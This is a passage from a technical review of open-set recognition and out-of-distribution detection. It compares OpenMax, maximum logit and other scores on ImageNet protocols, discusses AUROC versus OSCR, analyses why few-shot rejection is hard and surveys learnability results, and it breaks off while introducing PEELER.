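Most of the comparisons so far ranked methods by AUROC, and most placed OpenMax below the maximum logit. Bisgin and colleagues reported both AUROC and points from the OSCR curve. In one of their tests, the maximum logit did clearly better on AUROC, but OpenMax did clearly better at strict thresholds. OpenMax's advantage disappeared when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones.

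### Three protocols, three ways to train, five ways to score

The tests come from *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2023), which divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes according to its category tree, WordNet.

| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 116 dog classes | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 classes that are not animals |
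| 2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| 3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 from the same categories | 164 from the same categories |

In protocol 1, classification is hard because the network has to distinguish 116 kinds of dog, but rejection is easy because the unknowns are things like vehicles, devices and food. Protocol 3 is the opposite, and protocol 2 lies in between. Each known class has about 1,000 training images and 50 test images.

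Bisgin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each protocol in three ways. Plain softmax training uses only the known classes. Garbage-class training adds a single output for all the negative classes. Entropic open-set training also uses the negative classes but adds no output. They then tried five scoring methods on each network: maximum softmax, maximum logit, OpenMax, the Extreme Value Machine and PROSER.

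The Extreme Value Machine fits a Weibull distribution to each training example's smallest distances from other classes. An input's score for a class is the highest value it gets from any of that class's examples. PROSER adds outputs for "unknown" and continues training the network with artificial negatives, which it makes by blending the intermediate features of two examples from different known classes. Bisgin and colleagues rewrote PROSER's code because they could not use the original with a different network, and they corrected mistakes such as a missing check that the two blended examples come from different classes.

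Their OpenMax differs from the 2016 version. It measures distance in the features one layer before the logits, and uses cosine distance alone.

### The reversal on protocol 1

The table shows the results on protocol 1 after plain softmax training. The last four columns give the percentage of known inputs that the model accepts and classifies correctly when the threshold lets through 0.1%, 1%, 10% or all of the unknown inputs.

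| Scoring method | AUROC | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.1 | 7.7 | 31.9 | 55.0 | 67.8 |
| Maximum logit | 96.9 | 14.2 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| OpenMax | 92.0 | 27.9 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 69.0 |
| Extreme Value Machine | 91.6 | 4.1 | 30.7 | 58.9 | 67.3 |
| PROSER | 88.0 | – | – | 58.5 | 68.2 |

The maximum logit scores almost 5 points higher than OpenMax on AUROC, and 4 points higher when one unknown input in ten is accepted as known. When only one in a thousand is accepted, OpenMax correctly classifies almost twice as many known inputs as the maximum logit does.

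Both results can be true because AUROC averages over every threshold. Thresholds that accept less than 1% of unknown inputs account for only a hundredth of the area under the curve, so a method can do badly at those thresholds and still have an AUROC close to 100%.

In an exaggerated example with 1,000 unknown inputs, score A ranks five of them above every known input and the other 995 below. Its AUROC is 99.5%, but a threshold that accepts only one unknown input accepts no known inputs. Score B ranks half of the known inputs above every unknown input and spreads the other half evenly among the unknown ones. Its AUROC is only 75%, but an equally strict threshold accepts half of the known inputs.

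OpenMax behaves somewhat like score B. Bisgin and colleagues found that on a network with plain softmax training, OpenMax gives most unknown inputs very low scores but also sharply lowers the scores of many known ones. The lowered known scores reduce its AUROC, but few of the inputs that still score high are unknown.

AUROC also does not depend on whether the predicted label is correct, but this explains little of the reversal, which comes almost entirely from the choice of threshold. At the strictest threshold, OpenMax accepts about 40% of the known inputs it labels correctly, while the maximum logit accepts about 21%.

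OpenMax's lead at 0.1% is less secure than it looks because only about eight of Protocol 1's 8,300 unknown test images determine the threshold. If a few of the pictures of vehicles or furniture also show a dog, they could change the result considerably. *COSTARR* (2025) reports that a recent check of another dataset, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, found that its ImageNet unknowns overlap with the known classes by more than 40%. At 1%, where 83 images determine the threshold, OpenMax leads by 5 points.

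Bisgin and colleagues also tuned OpenMax to do well at strict thresholds. They chose the settings with the highest sum of correct classification rates at the four thresholds in the table, using validation images from the known and negative classes. The maximum logit has no settings to tune. But the tuning did not use the unknown classes, and in protocol 1 the negatives are animals while the unknowns are not.

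### Harder unknowns

On the other two protocols, plain softmax training gave these results.

| Scoring method | Protocol 2: AUROC | 1% | 10% | Protocol 3: AUROC | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 77.3 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 80.1 | – | 54.0 |
| Maximum logit | 85.2 | 28.0 | 50.1 | 83.6 | 21.1 | 51.9 |
| OpenMax | 75.9 | 17.3 | 41.6 | 81.0 | – | 54.6 |
| Extreme Value Machine | 82.0 | 18.9 | 45.2 | 81.5 | 18.2 | 52.4 |
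| PROSER | 79.8 | 22.3 | 47.4 | 79.5 | 24.6 | 51.8 |

OpenMax comes last on protocol 2 in all three columns. It does beat the maximum logit at 0.1%, by 8.3% to 4.3%, but the threshold there depends on about three images. On protocol 3 it comes first at 10%, but only 0.6 points above maximum softmax, and all five methods are within 3 points of each other. The maximum logit has the best AUROC on protocol 3 but the second-worst result at 10%.

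Bisgin and colleagues conclude that when known and unknown classes are similar, no method improves much on maximum softmax. They say OpenMax declines because it relies on distances within each class, which help mainly with inputs far from every class.

A dash means that no threshold was strict enough. On protocol 3, more than 1% of the unknown images received a probability so close to 1 that the software rounded it to 1. These images tie for the highest score, so a threshold has to accept all of them or none. Logits do not cause this problem because they have no upper limit. Computing the probabilities with more precision would break many of the ties, so a dash may reflect the software more than the method.

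### Entropic open-set training

The entropic open-set loss, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, treats known and negative examples differently. With $C$ known classes and softmax probabilities $p_j$, it is

$$J(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } c \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{C}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{C} \log p_j(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a negative example} \end{cases}$$

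The upper line is ordinary cross-entropy. The lower line, for negative examples, is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. With three classes, the loss is 2.03 for probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and 1.10 for probabilities of one third each. Training therefore pushes the network to give every known class the same probability for a negative example.

The loss also tends to shorten the feature vectors of negative examples. The network computes each logit by multiplying the feature vector by a set of weights, so if the layer adds no constants, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero and every probability equal. Dhamija and colleagues prove that this minimises the loss, although a long vector at right angles to all the weights would also minimise it.

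On protocol 1, this training raised OpenMax's correct classification rate from 27.9% to 36.2% at the 0.1% threshold, from 55.4% to 58.6% at 1%, and from 61.6% to 67.2% at 10%. Its accuracy with every input accepted stayed at about 69%. OpenMax had the best result of the five methods at the two strictest thresholds but came fourth on AUROC, with 95.4% against 97.9% for the maximum logit.

A likely reason is that the training and OpenMax detect different unknown inputs. Short feature vectors produce small logits, which spread the probability over many classes. Cosine distance does not depend on length, but it can identify an input whose feature vector is long and points in an unusual direction.

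The results on negative classes support this explanation. At 0.1%, maximum softmax on the same network reached 39.5% when the inputs to reject were new pictures of the negative classes, and 17.0% when they were unknown classes. OpenMax reached 38.5% and 36.2% respectively. It did not improve the result for the kinds of animals that the network had learned to reject, but it more than doubled the result for unknown classes.

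On protocol 3, the combination helped much less. OpenMax reached 57.4% at the 10% threshold after entropic training, and maximum softmax reached 56.8%.

Bisgin and colleagues found that entropic training almost always did better than a garbage class. In 2026, van den Bergh and colleagues found that the garbage class did better on the harder protocols, where entropic-type training often did worse than plain softmax. They obtained a similar result on protocol 2 with a Swin transformer, a different type of network.

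The weighting of the negatives may explain part of the disagreement. To balance the classes when training the garbage class, Bisgin and colleagues gave each negative image in protocol 1 about a seventieth of the weight of a known one, but they weighted all images equally in entropic training. They acknowledged that this difference might have affected the comparison. Van den Bergh and colleagues describe training the garbage class with unweighted cross-entropy. They also changed the optimiser, so the weighting may not be the only cause.

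In a small experiment, Van den Bergh and colleagues show that entropic-type training can harm recognition of a known class that resembles the negatives. They used digits as known classes and the letters A to M as negatives. A handwritten "i" or "l" can look like a 1, so training to shorten the vectors of those letters also shortened the vectors of ones. Depending on the scoring method, the networks accepted and correctly classified between 58.1% and 88.7% of ones, compared with over 96.7% for most other digits.

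### Tail sizes as large as the class

Bisgin and colleagues found that OpenMax worked best with tail sizes of 250 to 1,000, far larger than the 20 that Bendale and Boult used in 2016.

| Protocol | Best tail size, plain training | Best tail size, entropic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 750 | 250 |

The largest tail they tried was 1,000, so a larger one might have done better for classes with enough images. But with about 1,000 training images per class, a tail of 1,000 includes practically every correctly classified example. The Weibull curve then describes the whole class instead of its extremes, and extreme value theory no longer justifies choosing it.

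A tail this large would normally make OpenMax reject far too many known inputs. If the curve is fitted to the whole class, a known input at the median distance has an $F$ of about 0.5 and can lose up to half of its top logit. Bisgin and colleagues avoided this with the distance multiplier from the VAST package. For a Weibull distribution with shape 2, a multiplier of 2 lowers $F$ at the median distance from 0.50 to 0.16. Their best multipliers were between 1.5 and 2.3, but they tried none below 1.5, so the results do not show how well OpenMax would do without one.

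They suspected that OpenMax needs the multiplier because it measures distances on the images that trained the network. Training pulls those images towards their class mean, so new images of the same class may lie further from it. OpenMax would then treat many ordinary test images as outliers, because its curve is fitted to the training distances. They proposed fitting the curve to validation images instead but did not test this. Van den Bergh and colleagues still used training images and a multiplier.

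OpenMax's advantage on protocol 1 depends on these settings. With a tail of 100, a multiplier of 1.7 and $\alpha$ = 3, it had no usable threshold at 0.1% on the validation images and reached 19.1% at 1%. Maximum softmax did almost the same on the negative test images. With a small tail and stretched distances, $F$ is close to zero for most inputs, so OpenMax hardly changes the logits.

The best settings also vary between studies. Van den Bergh and colleagues selected them by the area under the OSCR curve, and after plain training they chose a tail size of 750 on protocols 1 and 2 but only 100 on protocol 3. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), including OpenMax co-developer Boult, say they abandoned extreme-value fits partly because of the effort this tuning takes and partly because the fits are sensitive to mislabelled training images. GHOST uses only the mean and spread of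 each feature within a class, so it has no tail size to choose.

### The dispute over AUROC

AUROC has a clear meaning, requires no threshold and does not depend on how many test inputs are unknown, so it is useful for comparing scores before anyone has decided how to use them. Vaze and colleagues follow standard practice in reporting it, and they give accuracy on the known classes separately.

Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" using AUROC for open-set recognition because it measures only how well a method separates known from unknown inputs, while a real system must operate at one threshold, usually a strict one. The maximum logit had the highest AUROC on every protocol, which seems to support Vaze and colleagues' case for it. Bisgin and colleagues consider that conclusion misleading because other methods often did better at particular thresholds.

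The objection about labels is the weaker one when several scores use the same network. For example, maximum softmax and maximum logit predict the same class for every input, so their accuracy is identical and AUROC measures how they differ. But separate figures for accuracy and AUROC still can't show whether the inputs a model accepts are the ones it labels correctly.

The objection about thresholds is stronger, but its importance depends on the application. If 100,000 unknown pictures arrive each day and a person has to check every picture the model accepts, accepting 10% of them creates 10,000 extra checks, while accepting 0.1% creates 100. Palechor and colleagues give such labour costs as the reason for concentrating on strict thresholds. They add that for an automated system with low security needs, classifying as many known inputs as possible may matter more.

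Unlike AUROC, the area under the OSCR curve takes account of the labels, but it still averages over all thresholds. Rabinowitz and colleagues point this out, although they report both areas. Bisgin and colleagues refused to compute the OSCR area because some methods' curves stop before reaching the strictest thresholds. All four of them also co-wrote the 2026 study with van den Bergh, which uses that area as one of its two main measures.

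Manuel Günther co-wrote the protocols and both later studies. He had previously worked in Boult's laboratory, where he helped develop the entropic open-set loss and the OSCR curve. The 2024 study therefore used a measure and favoured a training method that he had helped create. However, the code is public, and in the 2026 study this kind of training fails on the harder protocols.

Users of AUROC can also point out that the strict thresholds in these tables come from the unknown test images, whereas a real system has to set its threshold before it meets any unknown class. A threshold set to let through 0.1% of the negatives may let through far more of the unknowns.

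Operational open-set accuracy is meant to solve this by fixing the threshold beforehand and weighting known and unknown inputs equally. *COSTARR* predicts the threshold using a separate set of known images, and van den Bergh and colleagues use operational open-set accuracy alongside the OSCR area. *SmoothOperator* (2026) deliberately omits it and reports the OSCR area and the correct classification rate when 5% of unknowns are accepted as known.

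The maximum logit's lead on AUROC also depends on the network. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested two much larger ImageNet networks on four sets of unknown images. Maximum softmax beat the maximum logit on AUROC by 1 to 5 points in all eight comparisons.

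## Why a handful of labelled examples makes rejection hard

The ImageNet networks in the earlier comparisons learned each known class from about 1,000 labelled pictures, while a few-shot task usually provides one to ten per class. Xue, An and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Towards Few-Shot Learning in the Open World*, that so few examples make it difficult to draw precise boundaries around the known classes. Much of this difficulty comes from simple probability, so it affects any method that rejects inputs for being too far from the examples.

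### Setting a boundary

Suppose the exact centre of the class "pug" in feature space is available, and only the boundary has to come from the $K$ labelled pugs. A natural choice is to accept anything up to the distance of the farthest labelled pug. If a new pug comes at random from the same class, each of the $K+1$ pugs is equally likely to be the farthest from the centre. The chance that the model rejects the new one is therefore

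$$\frac{1}{K+1}$$

With five labelled examples, the chance that a new member of the class lies farther from a fixed class centre than all of them is 1 in 6. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 examples. With the 1,224 correctly classified pictures of the ImageNet class described earlier, it is less than 0.1%. These figures hold for any distance measure and any distribution without ties.

These figures are averages, and the result for a single task can be much worse. The boundary excludes more than a share $r$ of all pugs only if every labelled pug falls within the innermost $1-r$, which happens with probability $(1-r)^K$. With five examples, the boundary excludes more than 30% of pugs in about 17% of tasks and less than 5% of them in about 23% of tasks. The five pictures aren't enough to tell which kind of task it is. It takes 59 examples to be 95% sure that the boundary excludes at most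 5% of a class.

Moving the boundary outwards would accept more pugs, but also more unknown inputs. How far to move it depends on the shape of the tail. OpenMax estimates that shape with a Weibull fit, but five distances contain very little information about it.

### Estimating the centre

In practice, the centre also has to come from the labelled examples. Each example pulls the average towards itself, which a new input does not, so the examples look more typical than they are.

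Suppose the features of a class follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $D$ independent dimensions, and let $\bar x$ be the mean of the $K$ examples. The difference between one example and the mean is

$$x_i - \bar x = \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)x_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \ne i} x_j$$

In each dimension, its variance is $\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2\sigma^2 + \frac{K-1}{K^2}\sigma^2$, which simplifies to $\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\sigma^2$. A new input $x$ is independent of $\bar x$, so their variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^2/K$ simply add up. Over all $D$ dimensions, the expected squared distances are

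$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x_i - \bar x \rVert^2 = D\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar x \rVert^2 = D\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The standard deviations are $\sqrt{2D}\,\sigma^2$ times the same factors. The table gives squared distances and their standard deviations for 100 dimensions, in units of $\sigma^2$. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for comparison.

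| Examples per class | Labelled example to mean | New known input to mean | Chance of rejection if the centre were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 ± 28 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 ± 7 | 150 ± 21 | 33% |
| 5 | 80 ± 11 | 120 ± 17 | 17% |
| 10 | 90 ± 13 | 110 ± 16 | 9% |
| 20 | 95 ± 13 | 105 ± 15 | 5% |
| 100 | 99 ± 14 | 101 ± 14 | 1% |

When the centre is estimated from five labelled pugs, there is a more than 90% chance that a new pug lies farther from it than all five. The chance would be 1 in 6 if the centre were known exactly. A distribution fitted to the labelled distances would therefore treat most ordinary pugs as outliers. With only one example, the mean is the example itself, so its distance is zero and there is no tail to fit.

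The ratio between the two expected values, $(K+1)/(K-1)$, depends only on the number of examples, even if the features are correlated or not Gaussian. The overlap between the two ranges, however, depends on the number of dimensions. With 640 independent features, the ranges for five examples would be 512 ± 29 and 768 ± 43, which hardly overlap. Real features are correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones and the ranges overlap more.

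This bias is easy to correct when there are at least two examples. We can multiply the labelled squared distances by the ratio, which is 1.5 for five examples. We can also measure each example's distance from the mean of the other four, which gives an expected squared distance of 125, close to the 120 for new inputs. But there are still just five distances, so the chance of rejecting a new pug falls back only to about 1 in 6.

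AUROC can be high despite this problem, because an error in the estimated centre increases the distances of unknown inputs as well as those of new pugs. For example, suppose an unknown class has the same spread as the pugs, and the squared distance between the two true means is $60\sigma^2$. With five labelled pugs, the average squared distance from the estimated pug mean is $180\sigma^2$ for the unknown class and $120\sigma^2$ for new pugs. Distance is still useful for ranking inputs, but a boundary placed at the farthest labelled pug would reject nearly all of them, including new pugs.

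Some detectors also estimate how much a class varies in different directions. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, gives less weight to deviations in directions where the class varies a lot. This requires a covariance matrix, which has 205,120 separate entries for 640 features. A task with five classes and five examples of each has 25 pictures, and estimating the five class means uses up five degrees of freedom. A covariance matrix shared by all classes can therefore show variation in at most 20 directions. In the other 620, the estimated variance is zero, so the distance formula would divide by zero. Ignoring those directions discards most of the feature space, and assuming a small variance there makes slight deviations look very large.

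### What the examples have in common

A handful of examples can leave the known class ambiguous, even with a perfect measure of distance. Five pictures of pugs could be examples of "pug", "dog" or "pet". The model should reject a beagle if the user means "pug" but accept it if the user means "dog".

Five labelled pugs could be examples of "pug" or of "dog", and statistics can only partly settle which. If dogs came in ten equally common breeds, five random dogs would all be pugs only once in 100,000 times, so five pugs are strong evidence for "pug" if the user picked them at random from the intended class. But the same reasoning also favours ever narrower descriptions. If all five pugs are standing on grass, it favours "pug on grass", and the model might reject a pug on a sofa because the examples alone cannot establish that breed matters and grass does not.

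*Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) reports that most few-shot detection methods are sensitive to the background. This is especially risky when a known and an unknown class look alike, such as dogs and wolves. The paper adds that some classes are more diverse than others, so a boundary that fits one class may be too tight or too loose for another. With a single example, the model cannot measure a class's spread and has to estimate it from other classes.

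The other classes in the task hint at how broad each class is. A class of pugs alongside Newfoundlands suggests that the classes are breeds, but alongside cars and chairs it suggests that the class is "dog". Kvinge and colleagues call an input "out-of-support" if it comes from the same data distribution as the labelled examples but belongs to a class that has none. They argue that known and out-of-support classes differ only in "subtle and arbitrary ways", whereas OOD detectors are usually designed to detect larger differences.

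Their own method, GROOS, extends prototypical networks, which assign an input to the class with the nearest mean. GROOS adds a fixed point $\gamma$ that represents the data in general instead of any one class. It rejects an input that lies close enough to $\gamma$ compared with the class means. To work in every task, the network $h$ has to place each picture $x$ of class $c$ so that, for every other class $c'$,

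$$\lVert h(x) - \mu_c \rVert < \lVert h(x) - \gamma \rVert < \lVert h(x) - \mu_{c'} \rVert$$

The left inequality lets the model accept a pug when the support set contains pugs, and the right one lets it reject the same pug when the set contains only other breeds.

These conditions are hard to meet when classes are similar. Suppose, for simplicity, that every class mean is the same distance from $\gamma$ and every picture lies exactly at its class mean. The right-hand inequality then requires any two class means to be farther from each other than from $\gamma$, so their directions from $\gamma$ must differ by more than 60 degrees. A network that places two breeds of terrier in nearly the same direction therefore cannot reject pictures of one breed when it has examples only of the other.

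Training on similar tasks can teach a network which distinctions matter. When Kvinge and colleagues trained and tested models on different classes of the same dataset, GROOS reached an AUROC of 90.2% on CIFAR-100 and 90.6% on bird species. A simpler score, the distance to the nearest class mean, reached 88.6% and 89.2%. Both methods benefited from training on tasks that separated classes in the same way as the test.

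### When the known classes are new to the network

In ordinary open-set recognition, the network has trained on the known classes but not the unknown ones, which helps explain why known inputs tend to have longer feature vectors and larger logits. In a typical few-shot task, the network has trained on neither. If pugs are a known class and beagles an unknown one, both are equally new to the network. A score that measures familiarity therefore does little to separate them, and the network has to rely on the few labelled examples to tell them apart. In *HyperMix*, Mehta, Liang and colleagues (2023) identify this as the main added challenge compared with standard OOD detection.

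Rejection gets harder when the new task comes from a different kind of data. Kvinge and colleagues also trained models on ImageNet classes and tested them, without further training, on six datasets. The table gives AUROC.

| Test data | Distance to nearest class mean | GROOS | Centred GROOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Fruit | 95.3 | 91.2 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.1 | 74.3 | 80.6 |
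| Handwritten characters | 85.5 | 74.6 | 82.1 |
| Textures | 72.7 | 75.2 | 82.3 |
| Aircraft | 59.4 | 53.8 | 61.8 |

On CIFAR-100, GROOS fell from 90.2% to 74.3% when its training tasks came from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100. On aircraft images, no method did much better than chance. Centred GROOS performed best on most of the unfamiliar datasets, but it places $\gamma$ at the average of all the labelled and unlabelled images in the task, so it needs a batch of test inputs before it can assess any of them.

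The ImageNet row probably overstates how well the methods handle new classes. Kvinge and colleagues started from standard weights pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the network had very likely learned the "new" ones already.

A few-shot task also has no sample unknowns for choosing a threshold, like those Bendale and Boult used to tune OpenMax. Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues (2024) point out in *EOL* that training on few examples leads to poor calibration, so a model that gives a probability of 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time.

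The labelled examples allow only a rough check of a rejection threshold. Even if someone could set aside all 25 pictures in a five-way, five-shot task to test whether the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, each rejected picture would change the estimated acceptance rate by 4 percentage points. Tuning the threshold on tasks made from other classes provides more data, but it works on the new task only if distances there have a similar scale.

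### Detectors designed for plentiful data

Mehta and colleagues tested how well existing detectors cope with few examples, using CIFAR-FS and MiniImageNet, two datasets of small photographs with 100 classes each. They trained on 64 classes, validated on 16 and tested on the remaining 20. Each of the 400 test tasks had five known classes with five or ten examples each, ten queries from those classes and ten from other test classes. The unknown inputs were therefore near unknowns.

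Most of the detectors used the same few-shot classifier, which consists of a feature extractor and a hypernetwork, a small network that produces another network's weights. The hypernetwork turns each labelled example's features into classifier weights and averages these within each class, so it can build a classifier for a new task without further training. The table gives AUROC for several detectors that use this classifier.

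| Detector | CIFAR-FS, 5 examples | CIFAR-FS, 10 examples | MiniImageNet, 5 examples | MiniImageNet, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 78.4 | 81.4 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| ODIN | 78.7 | 81.8 | 72.9 | 75.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.7 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 63.6 |
| pNML | 60.4 | 66.4 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 81.7 | 83.1 | 73.8 | 74.8 |
| HyperMix | 82.4 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 77.5 |

ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input to separate known inputs further from unknown ones, but here it scored about the same as maximum softmax. The Mahalanobis detector greatly outperforms maximum softmax when there are many examples, but here it scored 12 to 15 points lower. pNML, which estimates how far the prediction is from the best achievable one, scored 13 to 18 points lower.

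Mehta and colleagues attribute both failures to the small number of examples. The Mahalanobis detector inverts a covariance matrix, and pNML inverts a similar matrix calculated from the labelled features. They compared the covariance matrices for few and many examples and found that the few-shot one was degenerate, as expected from the count of directions above.

Mehta and colleagues' adaptation of the Mahalanobis detector may partly explain its poor result. The original version learns how to combine scores from several layers. That step overfitted in the few-shot version, so they used the highest score from any layer instead. The layers have between 64 and 640 features, and scores from layers of such different sizes are not directly comparable.

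The entropy of the predicted probabilities scored 69.7% on CIFAR-FS with five examples. Its results with ten examples are identical on the two datasets, including the margins of error, so at least one of these results is probably a copying mistake.

Outlier exposure trains a model on negative examples in much the same way as entropic open-set training. Few-shot training makes these examples easy to get, because each training task uses only five of the 64 classes and the rest can serve as negatives. This beat maximum softmax in three of the four columns. It did not help with every classifier, and it lowered AUROC from 75.4% to 73.1% for prototypical networks on CIFAR-FS with five examples.

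HyperMix builds on the same idea by blending pictures during training. It combines a picture $x_1$ from one of the task's classes with a picture $x_2$ from outside them:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_1 + (1 - \lambda)x_2$$

HyperMix blends the target probabilities in the same proportion, with the outside picture counting equally towards all the known classes. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $x_1$ belongs to one of five known classes, the target is 0.68 for that class and 0.08 for each of the others. HyperMix also blends labelled pictures with one another before the hypernetwork produces the classifier weights. At test time, it uses the ordinary maximum softmax score to decide which inputs to reject, so all its gains come from training.

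HyperMix beat plain maximum softmax by about 2 to 4 points in every column. On CIFAR-FS, it beat outlier exposure by less than a point, so most of the gain there seems to come from using the other training classes as negatives. Rejection was still unreliable. With five examples per class and a threshold that accepted 90% of known inputs, HyperMix also accepted 54% of unknown inputs on CIFAR-FS and 66% on MiniImageNet.

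Mislabelled examples are very harmful in such small tasks, because one wrong picture among five moves the class mean a fifth of the way towards the wrong picture. Mehta and colleagues replaced part of the support set with pictures from unknown classes but kept the original labels. As the share of wrong pictures on CIFAR-FS rose from 10% to 40%, the AUROC of maximum softmax fell from 79.9% to 63.9%, and that of HyperMix from 81.9% to 66.4%.

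Maximum softmax is not necessarily the best choice for few-shot tasks, and distance can still be useful. In *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning*, Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues (2023) tested general-purpose outlier detectors and a nearest-class-mean classifier on MiniImageNet features. The table compares the AUROC of that classifier's highest probability with those of three of the detectors.

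| Score | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Distance to nearest labelled examples | 70.9 | 76.2 |
| Isolation forest | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| COPOD | 50.6 | 51.6 |

The detectors that fail are mostly those that have to estimate a detailed distribution from the labelled examples. COPOD, which uses the distribution of each feature to estimate how extreme an input is, was barely better than chance. With one example of each of five classes, it has only five values per feature from which to estimate that distribution. Distance to the nearest examples, which requires no covariance matrix or tail estimate, beat the highest probability by almost 6 points in both cases.

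### What learnability theory proves

Better algorithms might overcome some of these problems, so it is useful to know what any algorithm could achieve. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

Under one definition, OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known examples, gets as close as desired to the best achievable error as the number of those examples grows. It must do so at a common rate for every permitted combination of known and unknown distributions.

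Learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs is impossible without restrictions on the distributions, because unknown inputs may fall in the same region as known ones. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even if the two regions never overlap and the algorithm chooses from a family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way, and a finite one normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable.

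In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened this result. They also used a very simple family of classifiers to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable. Each classifier accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. If all the unknown inputs equal that number, no finite set of known examples is enough to identify it. As with the five pugs, the same examples fit several different boundaries.

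The positive results depend on further assumptions. Fang and colleagues prove that, for common types of neural network that are large enough, separated regions are learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the number of possible 224-by-224 colour pictures has more than 360,000 digits, so the condition gives little reassurance in practice.

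Unknown inputs are easier to reject when they are all more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible known input. A model can then accept everything within $\tau$ of a labelled example without accepting any unknown input. With more examples, the accepted region covers more of the known class. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this method always works with enough examples, but a fixed number is enough for all cases only under an additional assumption, such as a limit on the width of the known region.

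The number of examples needed to cover a known class can be enormous. Suppose the class is spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball of radius $2\tau$. The ball of radius $\tau$ around each example covers at most $(1/2)^{100}$ of the volume, or less than one part in $10^{30}$. With five examples, the model would reject practically every new member of the class. In two dimensions, each example could cover up to a quarter of the class. The share of new members rejected therefore depends heavily on how many directions the features actually vary in.

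Fang and colleagues leave open whether near unknowns can be detected. Garov and Chaudhuri partly answer this by proving that detection is learnable if the regions do not overlap and the density of either the known or the unknown inputs cannot change too abruptly. Their result again requires enough examples, and it does not establish whether a network's features for pugs and beagles meet those conditions.

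These theorems mostly describe what happens as the number of examples grows. Fang and colleagues show that, in some cases, the excess error shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. At that rate, halving the error takes about four times as many examples. But the result leaves out a constant factor that could be large, so it is of little use for estimating the error at $n = 5$.

The impossibility results do not rule out useful few-shot detection, because they concern algorithms that must work for a very broad range of distributions. Training on other classes can narrow that range by showing which differences between pictures usually matter. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, include such prior knowledge in a bound on the error of a few-shot model $f$. They use a second model $g$ with broad general knowledge, and prove that,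 with a chosen level of confidence,

$$\text{error}(f) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}_{\text{train}}(f)} + \text{TV}(g, f) + d + C$$

The first term measures how poorly $f$ fits the training data, and the second measures how much its predictions differ from those of $g$. The term $d$ reflects the difference between training and test data as measured with $g$, and $C$ depends on how flexible the family of models is. Fitting the few examples more closely often moves $f$ away from $g$, so reducing the first term tends to increase the second.

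The bound is a reason to keep a few-shot model close to a well-informed general one, but it does not show how many examples are enough, because the number of examples does not appear in it explicitly. Terms like $C$ usually shrink as that number grows. The error in this theorem is at most 1, so if $d$ and $C$ add up to more than 1 in a task with 25 labelled pictures, the bound does not limit the error any further.

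## OpenMax and meta-learned methods with one to five examples per class

Most few-shot open-set methods train a simple classifier on many practice tasks. Adding OpenMax to these classifiers has given small or inconsistent gains, and a plain distance score did far better.

### Prototype classifiers and episodic training

A prototype classifier represents each class by the average feature vector of its labelled examples, called the prototype. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of a picture and $\mu_k$ the prototype of class $k$, the classifier uses negative distances as logits:

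$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{-d(h(x),\,\mu_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(h(x),\,\mu_j)}}$$

The distance $d$ is usually the squared Euclidean distance. If a picture is at a squared distance of 1 from the pug prototype and 4 from the Newfoundland prototype, its logits are −1 and −4, and the softmax gives a 95% probability that it is a pug. Adding a class only requires averaging the embeddings of its examples.

Episodic training teaches $h$ to produce features that suit this classifier. In each episode, the program draws a few classes from the training data, computes a prototype for each class from one to five examples, and classifies other pictures of the same classes. It then adjusts $h$ to reduce the classification errors. The classes change from one episode to the next, so the network has to learn features that work for classes in general.

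### PEELER

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, added unseen classes to the episodes. Their method, PEELER, draws ten training classes at a time. Five of them supply the labelled examples, and all ten supply queries. The loss is

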